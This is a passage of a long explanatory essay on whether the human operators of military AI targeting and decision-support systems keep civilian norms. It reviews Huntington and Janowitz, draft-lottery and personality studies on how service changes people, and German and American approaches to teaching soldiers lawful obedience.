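# Whether the operators of military AI keep civilian norms, and what training and rotation do

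## Who operates military AI, and what it would mean to keep civilian norms

Military AI is a loose name for software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, recognise objects in pictures, propose targets, steer drones and run air defences. In most of these uses, a person still stands between the software's output and the use of force. That person may be a career soldier, but may also be a conscript, a reservist or someone called up in wartime, and many in these latter groups were recently civilians. Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether such people should keep their civilian values or adopt those of the service. The argument now matters for AI too, because governments have made human control over force one of their stated principles for the technology, as *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) recounts.

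An *operator* is someone who runs a military AI system, or who reviews or approves its output before anyone uses force. For example, a soldier in a targeting cell sees a house marked on a map, with a name, a score, and the phone and camera data behind the match. She can accept the recommendation, which sends it to the officer who orders strikes, or reject it, in which case it goes back to an analyst or goes no further. More recommendations are waiting, and her commander wants the queue shorter. This decision is her chance to act on any view she holds about killing a man on the basis of his phone records.

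The software on her screen is a *decision-support system*, which analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action to a human. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones used hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data to pick out tanks and soldiers in live video, sift phone calls and social media posts, and rank possible courses of action. Wood and colleagues argue against criticising "AI" in general, because a fault in one kind of system may be absent from another. Findings about the people who operate one kind may likewise not apply to those who operate another. A targeting analyst may have minutes or hours to decide, but Bode finds that an air-defence operator often has a couple of seconds to authorise fire, sometimes after a long stretch with nothing useful to do.

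*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) defines human agency with an AI system as the capacity to understand and foresee what the system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect its use. If an operator lacks that capacity, her values will not change whether a strike goes ahead. The experts whom Nadibaidze's team consulted therefore warned against reducing the human decision to a veto or a nominal approval, though their advice does not show how often armies follow it. Human agency in this sense differs from what psychologists call the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. A soldier can have either the capacity or the feeling without the other.

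### The kinds of operator

Armies fill these posts from several sources, and the source affects how much of civilian life an operator brings to the job. The lengths below are typical, but they vary considerably between countries.

| Operator | Route of entry | Length of service | Contact with civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript | The law compels them | Some months to about three years | Comes straight from home and soon returns; often home on leave |
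| Short-service volunteer | Signs a contract | A few years | Lives among soldiers but expects a civilian job afterwards |
| Career professional | Enlists or takes a commission, then stays | Often 20 years or more | Family and neighbours; workmates are nearly all military |
| Reservist | Trains part-time, often after full-time service | Days or weeks a year, months when called up | Civilian home and job for most of the year |
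| Mobilised civilian | Wartime law compels them, sometimes with no earlier service | Until the state releases them | A full civilian life that stops abruptly, then phone calls and leave |
| Contractor | A firm hires them | The length of the contract | Stays a civilian, outside the chain of command; usually builds, maintains or supplies data to the system |

These categories do not reliably separate people by motive or skill. The American sociologist Janowitz, in *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959), noted that many of the volunteers and reservists in the American air and naval forces had signed up because of pressure from the draft. A study comparing them with draftees would therefore have compared two groups that the draft had helped bring in. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre contrasts part-time soldiers, who may be highly specialised, with full-time soldiers,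 who tend to become generalists as they rise. It also reports the regulars' usual complaint that part-timers take too long to get ready for war. A reservist working at a data screen could well be a better analyst than a regular but less practised as a soldier.

### Norms, culture and two ways of misusing a machine

A norm is a shared standard of what is right or proper. Bode distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, understandings of appropriate behaviour that people rarely write down or discuss. She is writing about states, but both kinds also apply to individuals.

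*Civilian norms* are the standards about violence, obedience, law and responsibility that a person held before service and that people outside the forces share. An operator who believes that guilt needs proof, for example, may want more evidence than a phone number before accepting a match. *Military culture* consists of the values and habits that an armed force teaches and rewards. It can include praise for the crew that clears its queue fastest. It also includes the force's rules of restraint, such as *rules of engagement*, the orders that set when, against whom and with how much expected civilian harm soldiers may use force.

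*Professional socialisation* is the process by which training and daily service change a member's values and sense of role. For example, a recruit may at first ask why an order makes sense, and a year later ask only whether it came from the right officer. *Self-selection* is the tendency of people who already hold certain values to join or stay, and its results look the same as those of socialisation. Suppose 70 of every 100 soldiers would accept a strike that endangers a bystander, compared with 50 of every 100 civilians. Training could have produced the whole gap, but so could recruitment, if 70 of every 100 recruits already thought that way, or resignation, if soldiers who would reject the strike tended to leave sooner.

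*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, the software labels a lorry a rocket launcher, and the operator accepts the label because the score beside it is high, even though the video plainly shows a water tank. Wood and colleagues list automation bias among the common objections to decision-support systems. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. An operator who saw the software mistake a farmer for a gunman last week may now reject every match, including the correct ones.

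Trust or distrust of a program is not a moral value, but either can be mistaken for one. A soldier who rejects a target may be merciful or may simply distrust the program, while one who approves forty targets in a morning may be callous or may believe that the program is nearly always right. Counts of acceptances and rejections are therefore weak evidence about norms unless someone also knows what the operator saw and why she made each choice.

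### How service works on people

Armies once relied on a sudden break with civilian life. Janowitz calls this method shock treatment and gives as its best-known examples the Marine haircut and the "beast barracks" for new cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. Officers assumed that only a decisive break would last. Janowitz thought the method suited an older discipline based on domination but worked badly in technical branches, because specialists who must cooperate need attachment to their team more than fear of a sergeant. By the 1950s, in his account, American training had moved partway towards persuasion and group loyalty, but it often went back to polish and drill when the pressure of combat eased.

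The sociologist Erving Goffman defined a *total institution* as a place where many people live and work together under one formal routine, "cut off from the wider society for an appreciable period of time". Its central feature, according to *On the Characteristics of Total Institutions* (Goffman, 1961), is the breakdown of the barriers that ordinarily separate sleep, play and work. His examples, repeated in Jones and Fowles's *Total institutions*, include army barracks, prisons, mental hospitals and monasteries. The concept fits basic training well but much AI work poorly, since a targeting cell can be an office that people leave at the end of a shift.

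Some early evidence suggests that the separation matters. Janowitz reports a study by Richard Christie of 48 infantry training squads at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in the summer of 1952. Recruits who stayed in touch with home and family adjusted worst to training, and the amount of contact depended on how near the base they lived. Recruits do not choose where their parents live, so personality is a less likely explanation for this result than for most of its kind, though the study measured adjustment, not morals. Christie also found that recruits finished training feeling fitter and closer to one another, but with a lower opinion of their officers and sergeants.

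A second study in Janowitz's survey, by Hanan Selvin, suggests that the effects of training depend on the leaders who run it. Recruits whose company leaders ruled by fear worked off their frustration in more violent and deviant leisure, while recruits identified most with leaders who used persuasion. Two soldiers can therefore take officially the same course and learn rather different things about authority.

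Janowitz argued more broadly that people bring their civilian conditioning with them into the forces. He called it a fundamental error to picture the military as an organism that digests whatever comes in from outside. The conduct of the drafted soldier in the Second World War and in Korea was, he wrote, "just as much a function of his conditioning in civilian life" as of his training. Bode's work adds an influence that Janowitz did not consider, the routine use of the equipment. She argues that decades of designing and using automated air defences have settled, mostly without open debate, how small a human role counts as acceptable. If that holds for states, it may also hold for a crew. An operator who confirms the machine's choice a thousand times learns from that repetition what confirming normally involves, even if ethics training taught something different.

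### Three kinds of rotation

*Rotation* is the planned movement of people, and the word covers three practices with different purposes.

Soldiers rotate between civilian life and service when conscripts finish their term and go home, or when an army calls up reservists for some months and then releases them. Rotation gives a state more trained people than it pays full-time. Defenders of the citizen-soldier also expect it to keep the ranks filled with people who will soon live among civilians again and have to answer to them.

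Rotation moves a soldier from one post to another, for example from a targeting cell to a staff job after two years. Armies use it to produce commanders with broad experience and to share out the unpopular jobs. In a passage in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* (1960), Janowitz treated "continuous rotation of persons through official roles" as an ordinary feature of the modern military. In Christie's squads, trainees who took turns in the squad's leadership adjusted strikingly better than those who never had the chance, which is slight evidence that moving people through roles can help them. The obvious drawback for an operator of complex software is that she may leave just as she has learned where the software fails.

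Rotation periodically takes people off combat duty to rest, whether they are in the fighting or watching it on a screen. The main aim is to limit exhaustion and psychological injury. A more speculative aim is to keep killing from becoming routine.

A single order can combine different kinds of rotation. When a reservist goes home after four months at a targeting desk, he leaves combat duty and returns to civilian life on the same day. If his judgment is different at the next call-up, the cause may be rest, his family, or an argument with his neighbours about the war. Applying evidence about one kind of rotation to another therefore requires some care.

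### Huntington's separate profession and Janowitz's connected one

The dispute over whether an army should want its people to stay civilian in outlook predates military AI. In the United States it goes back at least to two generals: Emory Upton, who admired the Prussian system and wanted a standing professional force, and John McAuley Palmer, who defended an army of citizen-soldiers close to society. The political scientist Samuel Huntington took Upton's side in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), as Brooks explains in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020).

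Huntington classed officership as a profession, like medicine and law. He held that a profession is marked by "expertise, responsibility, and corporateness" (quoted in an article from National Defense University Press, 2017), the last meaning a shared sense of belonging to a distinct body. He built his theory of *objective control* on this idea. Civilian leaders decide when to use force and for what ends. Officers decide how, and in return for that autonomy they stay out of politics altogether. He argued that a highly professional officer corps will then serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state" (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*).

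The bargain required distance from society. Huntington believed in a distinct "military mind", and he distrusted the citizen-soldier for combining military and civilian values, which he wanted kept separate. His ideal was West Point, which he contrasted with the cluttered little town outside its gate and called "a bit of Sparta in the midst of Babylon". *West Point in Review*, an American Heritage article that quotes the line, later described civilian influences inside the gate, including stereos in the senior cadets' rooms, rock groups at the student centre and a pregnant captain who was also a paratrooper. Some still want the military to keep its distance. A 2015 NDU Press article credits the Marine Corps with knowing that socialising recruits requires "a certain countercultural stance toward American society", and suggests that the other services may have to follow.

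Janowitz replied in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) with a model he called a constabulary force. Its officers would be ready to act at any moment but "committed to the minimum use of force" (quoted in The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks*), and they would seek workable relations between states rather than victory. Arthur Larson compared Huntington and Janowitz in a 1974 article (abstract reprinted by Contemporary Thinkers). In Larson's account, Huntington's professional is concerned with winning efficiently, without regard to non-military considerations, while Janowitz's is concerned with measured force and aware of politics.

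In the extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Janowitz forecast that the temporary citizen-soldier would become less important and the full professional more so. He did not champion the draft in these texts, and he expected other things to hold the force and society together, above all the force's dependence on civilian technology and on technicians with a civilian outlook. He thought this process had limits, because an organisation that must be ready to fight will go on admiring the commander above the engineer. He also warned that an all-volunteer force may select people "who will more readily conform".

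Neither Huntington nor Janowitz wrote about soldiers who check a computer's target list, so this paragraph extends their views to that case. For Huntington, an operator's restraint would come from professional standards. The operator would check that the identification is sound and that the strike falls within orders, and would leave doubts about the war itself to the civilian government. The weak point would be the half-trained conscript. For Janowitz, restraint would depend more on the operator's ties to the society the force serves, so the weak point would be the career specialist who has spent fifteen years among people who agree with him.

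Brooks notes that Huntington counted only officers as members of the military profession. Many operators are enlisted soldiers or conscripts, so Huntington's account of why a professional can be trusted with violence does not cover them. Brooks also objects that the norm of an apolitical profession is weak even among those it does cover. Surveys find that a significant number of American military personnel do not think they need to be apolitical or nonpartisan.

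### Why "civilian" does not mean "more humane"

Civilian norms are sometimes gentler than military ones and sometimes harsher, though much of the worry about soldiers losing them assumes that they are gentler. A man whose town was shelled last month, and who now flies a drone over the army that shelled it, may want revenge, a wish he brought from home. His army has to teach him that he may not kill an enemy who has surrendered. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which few civilians have reason to study, forbids killing prisoners of war and requires states to include its rules in military instruction.

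Reluctance to serve does not prove that a person is averse to violence either. In May 1952, during the Korean War, Cornell University researchers found that 83 per cent of 2,975 university students felt essentially negative about their service obligation. Their reasons were mostly personal, such as disrupted plans and the influence of friends and family. Janowitz, who reports the survey, thought that Americans disliked the draft because they saw it as government intrusion, and that they had no deep objection to organised violence.

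A civilian style of leadership does not make a force humane. Janowitz observed that armies everywhere were moving from command by fear towards persuasion and group loyalty, much as large companies were. To show how far group loyalty could develop inside a rigid command structure, he cited the brotherhood of the Waffen SS, the armed branch of the Nazi party's SS.

The norms that matter most for an operator are *restraint norms*, which are shared standards against harming civilians or prisoners. People can learn them before or during service. An operator could hold them even after losing nearly every civilian habit, and someone who stays thoroughly civilian might never have held them.

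### Three questions in place of one

"Do operators keep civilian norms?" is really three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

To learn whether military service changes people's values, researchers need to question the same people before and after they serve, and compare them with people of the same age who did not serve. A survey of serving soldiers cannot show whether they acquired their values in the army or already held them when they joined.

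Human operators can act as a check on unlawful orders only if their values affect the decisions they make with a machine. A soldier may believe that doubtful cases call for caution and still approve one, because she has only twenty seconds to decide or because she takes the score on the screen as proof. The best evidence would come from giving people with different values the same recommendation and watching what they do, or from records of real targeting decisions, which armies seldom release.

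An army cannot choose how its operators grew up, but it does choose what to teach them and how long to keep them at the desk. The question is whether training or rotation can change operators' values or their decisions. Either might change what operators believe without changing what they decide, or improve their decisions without changing their beliefs. For example, training could teach a crew to recognise a false match even if the crew still wants revenge.

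## Conscripts and volunteers before and after service

*Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (Bachman and colleagues, 2000) reports that American military personnel are, on average, more patriotic, nationalist, conservative and traditional than American civilians. Self-selection could explain this gap just as well as socialisation.

If service creates the gap, an army that wants the operators of its AI to keep civilian norms could narrow it by training them differently or sending them home sooner. If recruitment creates it, those measures would do little, and the army would have to look at whom it recruits.

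### Splitting a gap of 13 points

Suppose researchers ask recruits and civilians of the same age how strongly they agree that a soldier should carry out any order at once, and score the answers from 0 to 100. They ask both groups again a year later, when the recruits have finished their service. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 60 | 64 | +4 |
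| Civilians | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Gap | 10 | 13 | +3 |

A researcher who arrived only at the end would see a gap of 13 points and might blame the army for all of it. But 10 of those points separated the groups before anyone put on a uniform, and they are the work of self-selection. The recruits then rose by 4 points, while the civilians rose by 1 with no service at all, perhaps because they were a year older or had followed a war in the news. Socialisation therefore accounts for only 3 points:

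(64 − 60) − (51 − 50) = 3

This subtraction assumes that the recruits' scores would also have risen by 1 point if they had stayed at home. But young people who want to join up may already be becoming more military in their views, say because their friends are joining too, and might have continued to do so without serving.

Drop-out can also create an apparent change in attitudes. Suppose a fifth of the recruits scored 44 at the start and then left training or stopped answering questionnaires. The rest would have averaged 64 from the first day, so drop-out would explain the whole rise from 60 to 64 without anyone having changed his mind. Researchers try to limit such problems by pairing each soldier with a civilian who was similar before service, but they can only match people on traits they thought to measure.

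### Why lotteries and abolished drafts are better evidence

A draft lottery removes most of this problem because chance decides who has to serve. For most of the twentieth century, Argentina held one for each year's young men and broadcast it on national radio and television. The draw assigned a lottery number from 1 to 1,000 to each combination of the last three digits of the national identity number. The authorities later set a cutoff, and men above it had to serve. Men whose identity numbers ended in 417 should not have differed in temperament, on average, from men whose numbers ended in 418. If men with high lottery numbers hold different views thirty years later than men with low ones, service is the likely cause, even if no one surveyed them beforehand.

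The Argentine draft lottery did not fully determine who served. Some men failed the medical examination, or arranged to fail it, and a few volunteered. *Nation-Building Through Military Service* (Ronconi and Ramos-Toro, 2023) surveyed men who had been through the draw and found that 12 per cent of those with low numbers had served anyway, and that a high number raised the chance of serving by 39 percentage points. Because some men had influenced whether they served, comparing those who served with those who did not would introduce selection bias. The paper instead compares men with high numbers to men with low numbers, then divides the difference in outcomes by 0.39, because only about 39 in every 100 men served on account of their number. The resulting estimate applies to those men and may not hold for eager volunteers or for men who would have dodged any draft.

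When a country abolishes conscription, it creates a rough equivalent of a draft lottery. Men born in one year are called up, men born the next year are not, and none of them chose his year of birth. Using a method called regression discontinuity, researchers can plot the trend in attitudes by birth year on each side of the cutoff and look for a jump where the draft stops. In countries that drafted only men, women serve as a check, because a jump in their views at the same birth year would point to a cause other than military service.

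Neither comparison works for veterans who volunteered, because they differ from civilians in having wanted, at least for a time, to be soldiers.

### Trust in parliament and pride in the nation

The largest European study suggests that conscription weakens young people's ties to the state, contrary to what politicians who want to bring back the draft often expect. In *Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, Bove, Di Leo and Giani used reforms that ended conscription in 15 European countries, most of them from 1995 onwards. Their data came from the European Social Survey, in which people rated their trust in the legal system, parliament, political parties and politicians from 0 to 10 between 2002 and 2018.

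Men born just too late for the draft trusted these institutions more than the last men subject to it. The estimated difference was 0.026 (standard error 0.008) on an index from 0 to 1 that combines the four answers, or roughly a quarter of a point on the original scale. The sample was about 12,500 men born within seven years of the change. Among women the estimate was 0.008, which could easily be due to chance.

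A quarter of a point is a small difference for any one person, but it is lasting and extends across whole generations of men. The contrast with women is also a little weaker than the article suggests. Bove and his co-authors call the difference between the sexes significant for all four institutions, but their test values exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 only for the legal system (2.03) and parties (2.27). The value for parliament is just below it at 1.90, and the value for politicians is 1.32.

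Bove and colleagues think service lowers trust because isolation, drill and comradeship lead recruits to share norms that place the armed forces above political institutions. If so, draftees should hold more uniform views than exempted men. The draftees' answers did vary less, though the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers found no sign that schooling explained the lower trust. The effect also did not depend on whether the government in power at the interview had the same political leaning as the one that ended the draft, so gratitude to a party is an unlikely cause. These tests do not rule out resentment. A man who lost a year to guard duty may think less of the state that took it from him, even if he absorbed no military values.

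The study also compares men who were liable to serve with men who were not, regardless of whether they actually served. In Germany, Italy and Spain, a sizeable share of men chose civilian service instead, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The main analysis excludes university graduates because students could often postpone service, and the effect is smaller when they are included.

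The results from Argentina were different. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro surveyed 3,086 men born between 1944 and 1975 online in 2022, decades after most had finished a service that typically lasted a year. Service raised an index of national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average man to about the 59th percentile. It had no detectable effect on an index of civic values, which combined voting, views on tax evasion, and approval of people who take the law into their own hands when the state fails to punish criminals. The estimate was 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10, so the surveys could have missed a real effect of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro also found no significant effect on trust in the armed forces, trust in the Supreme Court, or altruism.

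Service also brought these men closer to people unlike themselves in civilian life. Asked how many of ten Argentinians resembled them in the most important things, men with low draft lottery numbers answered about four, and service raised that number by 0.65. Former conscripts were less likely to object to indigenous neighbours. Men from poorer families became 17 percentage points more likely to have someone with a degree among their close confidants, and non-Catholics became 22 points more likely to have a practising Catholic among theirs. Defenders of the citizen-soldier hope for this kind of mixing. But national feeling rose even in men who had met few people unlike themselves in the barracks, so mixing was not the main source of the increase.

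The most telling result is that the effects of service varied with the government in power. Half of the generations in the sample served under military rule, and these men had relatively worse civic values afterwards than those who served after the return to democracy. Men who served under a protectionist government leaned towards regulation, while those who served under a free-market one disliked it more. "Military culture" therefore seems too general a name for whatever changes recruits, since men who serve equally long in the same army can learn different things under different governments.

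### A lottery in a conflict zone

Thailand also drafts by lottery, and parts of its south have had an insurgency since 2004. Men report for the draft at 21 and may volunteer on the spot. If too few do, the rest draw cards. Men who draw red serve, typically for about two years, and men who draw black go home. *Armed Violence and Patriarchal Values* (Bjarnegård, Engvall and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,500 men who drew red with 1,500 who drew black. It left volunteers out of this comparison because they had chosen to serve.

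The researchers asked whether men make better political leaders and business executives, whether university matters more for a boy, whether the husband should make the important decisions, and whether a woman should put up with violence to hold the family together. On an index running from −2.70 to 2.08, the men who had served averaged 0.007 and the others −0.011. Chance alone would often produce a difference that small. The researchers also found no effect on any of the five questions taken separately, or when they looked only at the 41 per cent of conscripts who had been exposed to violence in the conflict.

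Two years of military service made men more likely to think that a man who has served deserves more respect than one who has not, but it did not change their views on women. This null result is more convincing because the same survey detected a change in another attitude.

The same researchers also looked at who joins armed groups by choice. Among men in the conflict provinces, 37 per cent of the least patriarchal had taken part in village militias, compared with 60 per cent of the most patriarchal. For the Rangers, a paramilitary force that goes on small foot patrols in dangerous areas, the shares were 24 and 34 per cent. The men were asked about their attitudes after joining, so militia life could have shaped some of their answers. The evidence from the lottery makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a conscript in a regular unit has a different experience from a Ranger.

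If the pattern holds elsewhere, a volunteer force can be harsher than the society around it without having taught anyone to be harsh. Military ethics lessons would then be correcting attitudes that recruits brought from home. The Thai result is limited, though, because a quarter of the men have no score on the index. The interviewers also found respondents through village headmen and chains of acquaintances, so men who had moved away may be missing.

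### Personality in Germany and Switzerland

Psychologists have asked whether service changes character as well as opinions. They usually measure five broad traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Agreeableness, meaning warmth and cooperation, is the trait most obviously connected with harm, and low scores are associated with aggression and conflict in relationships.

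Until 2011 young German men had to do military service, or civilian service if they objected on grounds of conscience. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, followed men from their last years at school into military or civilian service, which then lasted nine months. Those who chose the army were already 0.29 standard deviations less agreeable at school, and slightly less neurotic and less open to new experience. The researchers then matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar before service.

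Both groups became more agreeable, as people of that age generally do, but the soldiers changed less. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) gives the rises as 0.21 standard deviations for soldiers and 0.32 for civilians. A difference of 0.11 would put the average soldier at about the 46th percentile of civilians. It is well under half the size of the gap that existed before service, so most of the difference between the groups here comes from self-selection, as in the invented example.

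The soldiers were still less agreeable than their civilian peers five years after training, by which time many had gone to university or found jobs. Combat is unlikely to explain this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, Jackson notes that most of these men never saw combat, and he calls the changes small. A more serious doubt is that civilian service often involved caring for sick or old people, which may have made the comparison group more agreeable. In that case, the study could have found the same difference even if military service had no effect.

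A second German study did not reproduce the effect. Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, used a national household panel with men from every type of school, whereas Jackson's men were all bound for higher education. The initial gap was almost identical, at 0.33 standard deviations. But on a seven-point scale, the soldiers' agreeableness rose from 5.08 to 5.17 while the civilians' fell from 5.38 to 5.20, so if anything the groups moved closer together. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and its sample of 55 soldiers and 74 civilians would usually miss an effect of 0.11, so it cannot refute the earlier result. Two German samples now provide evidence of selection, but only one provides evidence of change.

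The most recent study, *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, 2026), began with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians and measured them four times over 54 weeks, starting before the soldiers' 18-week basic training. There was again a selection effect, as the soldiers were more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians before training. During training, the soldiers gained more than the civilians in extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem. The researchers do not report a difference in agreeableness. After training, the two groups changed at the same rate, so the soldiers' lead stayed the same.

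This result seems to favour basic training, but it needs some caution. The number of participants fell from 1,632 to 288 across the assessments, so the earlier warning about drop-out applies. If unhappy recruits were the first to stop answering, those who remained would look calmer and more confident than the original intake. The lead researcher also works at the Military Academy at ETH Zurich, where he has studied how to select officers and staff the forces. This does not make the result wrong, but an independent repetition would be useful.

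### People who sign up by choice

Most of the evidence so far concerns conscripted men, but career specialists chose the work. The effects of service are harder to study in volunteers because volunteers are not selected by lottery and may have differed from civilians before they joined.

The studies agree most about what volunteers are like when they enter service. Bachman and colleagues found that young men who entered the American forces were already slightly more hawkish than their counterparts in civilian jobs. In surveys, senior officers are also more conservative and more militant than civilians on many issues, but this is weak evidence about the effects of service, because officers with doubts may have left or missed promotion.

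*Conservatives are more likely to volunteer for military service* (Chatagnier, 2022) describes an attempt to separate the two causes in the United States. Chatagnier and Jonathan Klingler surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans in each of two waves, about half of them veterans. To estimate the effect of service, they matched veterans with non-veterans on eleven predictors of joining, such as a parent's service and growing up near a base. To estimate selection, they compared veterans who said they had joined freely with those who said the draft had compelled or pushed them.

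Selection and service had opposite effects. Free volunteers were more conservative and more Republican than draftees, as expected from selection. Yet veterans as a whole were more liberal and more likely to be Democrats than matched non-veterans, mainly because of their views on social issues. Chatagnier suggests that close ties with a broad group of comrades may make people more tolerant, which would fit the Argentine friendships. Selection had the larger effect, so veterans were still to the right of other Americans.

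The method relies on memory, since no one measured these people before they joined. A veteran may describe himself as a reluctant recruit because he has since come to dislike the war. The leftward shift is still worth taking seriously, because if the matching had missed some conservative leaning that leads people to enlist, the veterans should have looked more conservative than their matches, and they looked less so. A matching error could explain the shift only if the non-veterans were unusually conservative for people of their background.

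Two further studies of values, both summarised by Bjarnegård and colleagues, had different results. Sundberg questioned Swedish soldiers before and after a tour in Afghanistan and found their values largely stable, with minor effects from combat. In Canada, Nicol and colleagues found that military training raised scores on social dominance orientation, a measure of how strongly a person favours some groups ranking above others. An army can presumably reward a belief in hierarchy more easily than a change in basic values.

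### What future officers think of their own norms

Huntington trusted professional standards rather than civilian values, so it matters whether future officers hold those standards. *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022) reports a survey of 1,468 West Point cadets, conducted in December 2019 and January 2020, about the division of labour between officers and politicians and about staying out of party politics.

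The answers fell into five patterns. Some cadets held Huntington's view, some rejected it, some were inconsistent, and some would not commit themselves. The remaining quarter or so had what the researchers call motivated norms. They supported the rules when it was convenient and dropped them when they clashed with party loyalties. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) call this "selective endorsement" in *Following Orders or Following the Oath?*, a later article from the same survey.

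The survey also contained the closest thing in this literature to a question about obedience. Few cadets would openly admit to putting orders above democracy, so the researchers used a list experiment. For example, half of a group might read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half does the same with those four plus a sensitive one. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 per cent of people would agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody would have had to admit it. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), a preprint on the survey, reports that a significant number of cadets put following orders above upholding democratic traditions. The preprint links this to Janowitz's fear that an army separate from society would develop attitudes hostile to democracy.

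The researchers questioned the cadets only once, part-way through their education, and had no scores from before they arrived, so the results don't show whether West Point taught them that.

### From attitudes to decisions at a screen

These researchers measured trust, personality, national pride, and views on women and politics. None of them observed how soldiers responded to an unlawful order or a doubtful target. Applying their findings to an operator who has a minute to accept or reject a match requires a further argument, and the same finding can often support opposite conclusions.

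Agreeableness is the best example of a trait that could affect an operator's decisions in opposite ways. A warm person may be more reluctant to approve a strike that could kill a family. But agreeable people are also cooperative, so the same operator may find it harder to tell an impatient commander that the queue will have to wait. If service slows the growth of agreeableness, as Jackson and colleagues found, it might make operators less merciful or more willing to argue. Conscientiousness, which rose in the Swiss recruits, could lead an operator to check every source behind a recommendation, or to follow the procedure faithfully even when it is flawed.

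Trust in institutions is also hard to interpret. A soldier who distrusts parliament might ignore its laws, or might be quicker to suspect orders from politicians. The Argentine question about taking the law into one's own hands is more relevant because it concerns punishing suspects outside the law, and service did not detectably change the answers. But someone can disapprove of lynching and still see a drone strike as different because the state ordered it.

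There is a little evidence on conduct. Bjarnegård and colleagues cite Lindo and Stoecker, who found that American men who served during the Vietnam War were more likely to go to prison later for violent crimes. This suggests that wartime service can affect what people do as well as what they tell interviewers. But a violent crime in private life is very different from a targeting decision, where the violence is authorised and what matters is whether someone will hold back.

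### Whether longer service changes people more

No study described here shows that a third year of service changes people more than the first. Evidence on this question would be useful because armies can set the length of service.

Comparing these studies by length of service does not show whether longer service changes people more, because the researchers measured different things in different armies. Eighteen weeks in Switzerland changed several traits, a year in Argentina raised national pride, and two years in Thailand did not change views on women.

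Bove and colleagues added the number of months of service that each man would have faced to their analysis, and the loss of trust stayed about the same. Differences in length between countries and periods therefore do not explain the main finding. The researchers did not estimate the effect separately for short and long terms, so six months and eighteen could still have different effects. Thai terms also vary, but the shorter ones go to better-educated men who volunteer, so any comparison would mix the effect of length with those of schooling and choice.

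The Swiss data hint that change comes early, since the soldiers pulled ahead during basic training and not afterwards. But the later measurements came after training had ended, so they are better evidence of whether the gains lasted than of whether further service would have added to them. Work by Guimond, which Bjarnegård and colleagues also cite, indicates that the intensity and stage of military socialisation matter. If so, months of service alone would be a poor measure of exposure.

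*From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) compares Americans at different points in a military career, using a survey of more than 1,200 West Point cadets and mid-grade to senior officers conducted between 2017 and 2020. Northwest Military (2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of all respondents agreed that people who have never served should refrain from questioning or criticising the military, but cadets were three times as likely to agree as seasoned officers. The article also reports a suggestion that long exposure to professional norms may explain the difference.

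If that is right, long service made officers more willing to hear criticism from civilians, the opposite of what people who worry about a closed military caste would expect. But the comparison was between different people at one time, and no one was followed from cadet to colonel. Cadets who looked down on civilians may have left the army before they became senior. The older officers also grew up in another period, and may already have been more modest about their service at 20.

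Germany's old draft could provide a better test. Service lasted 18 months in the late 1960s and six months by the time conscription ended, according to Schult and Sparfeldt. Men born just before and just after the cutoff for each reduction had no say in how long they served. Comparing their attitudes, with women of the same ages as a check, would show how the extra months affected them.

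## Teaching norms: Germany's citizen in uniform and American ethics training

The German conscripts in the personality studies served in an army whose official doctrine, *Innere Führung* ("inner leadership"), aimed to stop soldiers from becoming a separate caste. Its ideal soldier is the "citizen in uniform", who keeps his rights, political opinions and conscience while he serves. American ethics training has the narrower aim of teaching soldiers how to treat civilians and prisoners, and researchers have measured its results more closely.

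### Why West Germany wanted soldiers to stay citizens

West Germany had no armed forces for its first six years. In October 1950, former officers met at Himmerod monastery in the Eifel hills to discuss what the country could contribute to the defence of Western Europe. One of them, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, wrote the part of their memorandum on the internal order of a future army and later developed the idea of the citizen in uniform.

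The planners had two bad precedents. *Innere Führung*, the regulation that sets out the doctrine for today's German armed forces, describes the Reichswehr of the 1920s as a state within the state and says the Wehrmacht then became an increasingly compliant instrument of Nazism. *50 Jahre Bundeswehr, 50 Jahre »Innere Führung«*, by a commission of experts at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, says the reform was meant to end the traditional opposition between the military and a pluralist democracy.

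This history makes Huntington's bargain, in which officers obey civilian leaders and society leaves them alone, look less safe. The Reichswehr kept its distance from society without becoming democratic, and the Wehrmacht obeyed a government that ordered crimes. The reformers therefore had to limit both soldiers' separation from society and their obedience.

### What German law asks of a soldier

Germany's Soldiers' Act requires soldiers to carry out orders conscientiously, completely and at once. But superiors may give orders only for official purposes and within the law, including international law. Soldiers may refuse an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, and they must refuse one that would make them commit a crime.

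Instructors teach these limits with everyday examples. The Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a set of slides from the air force's school for non-commissioned officers, uses an order to humiliate someone and an order to clean a superior's private car. Soldiers of every rank have to ask whether an order is lawful.

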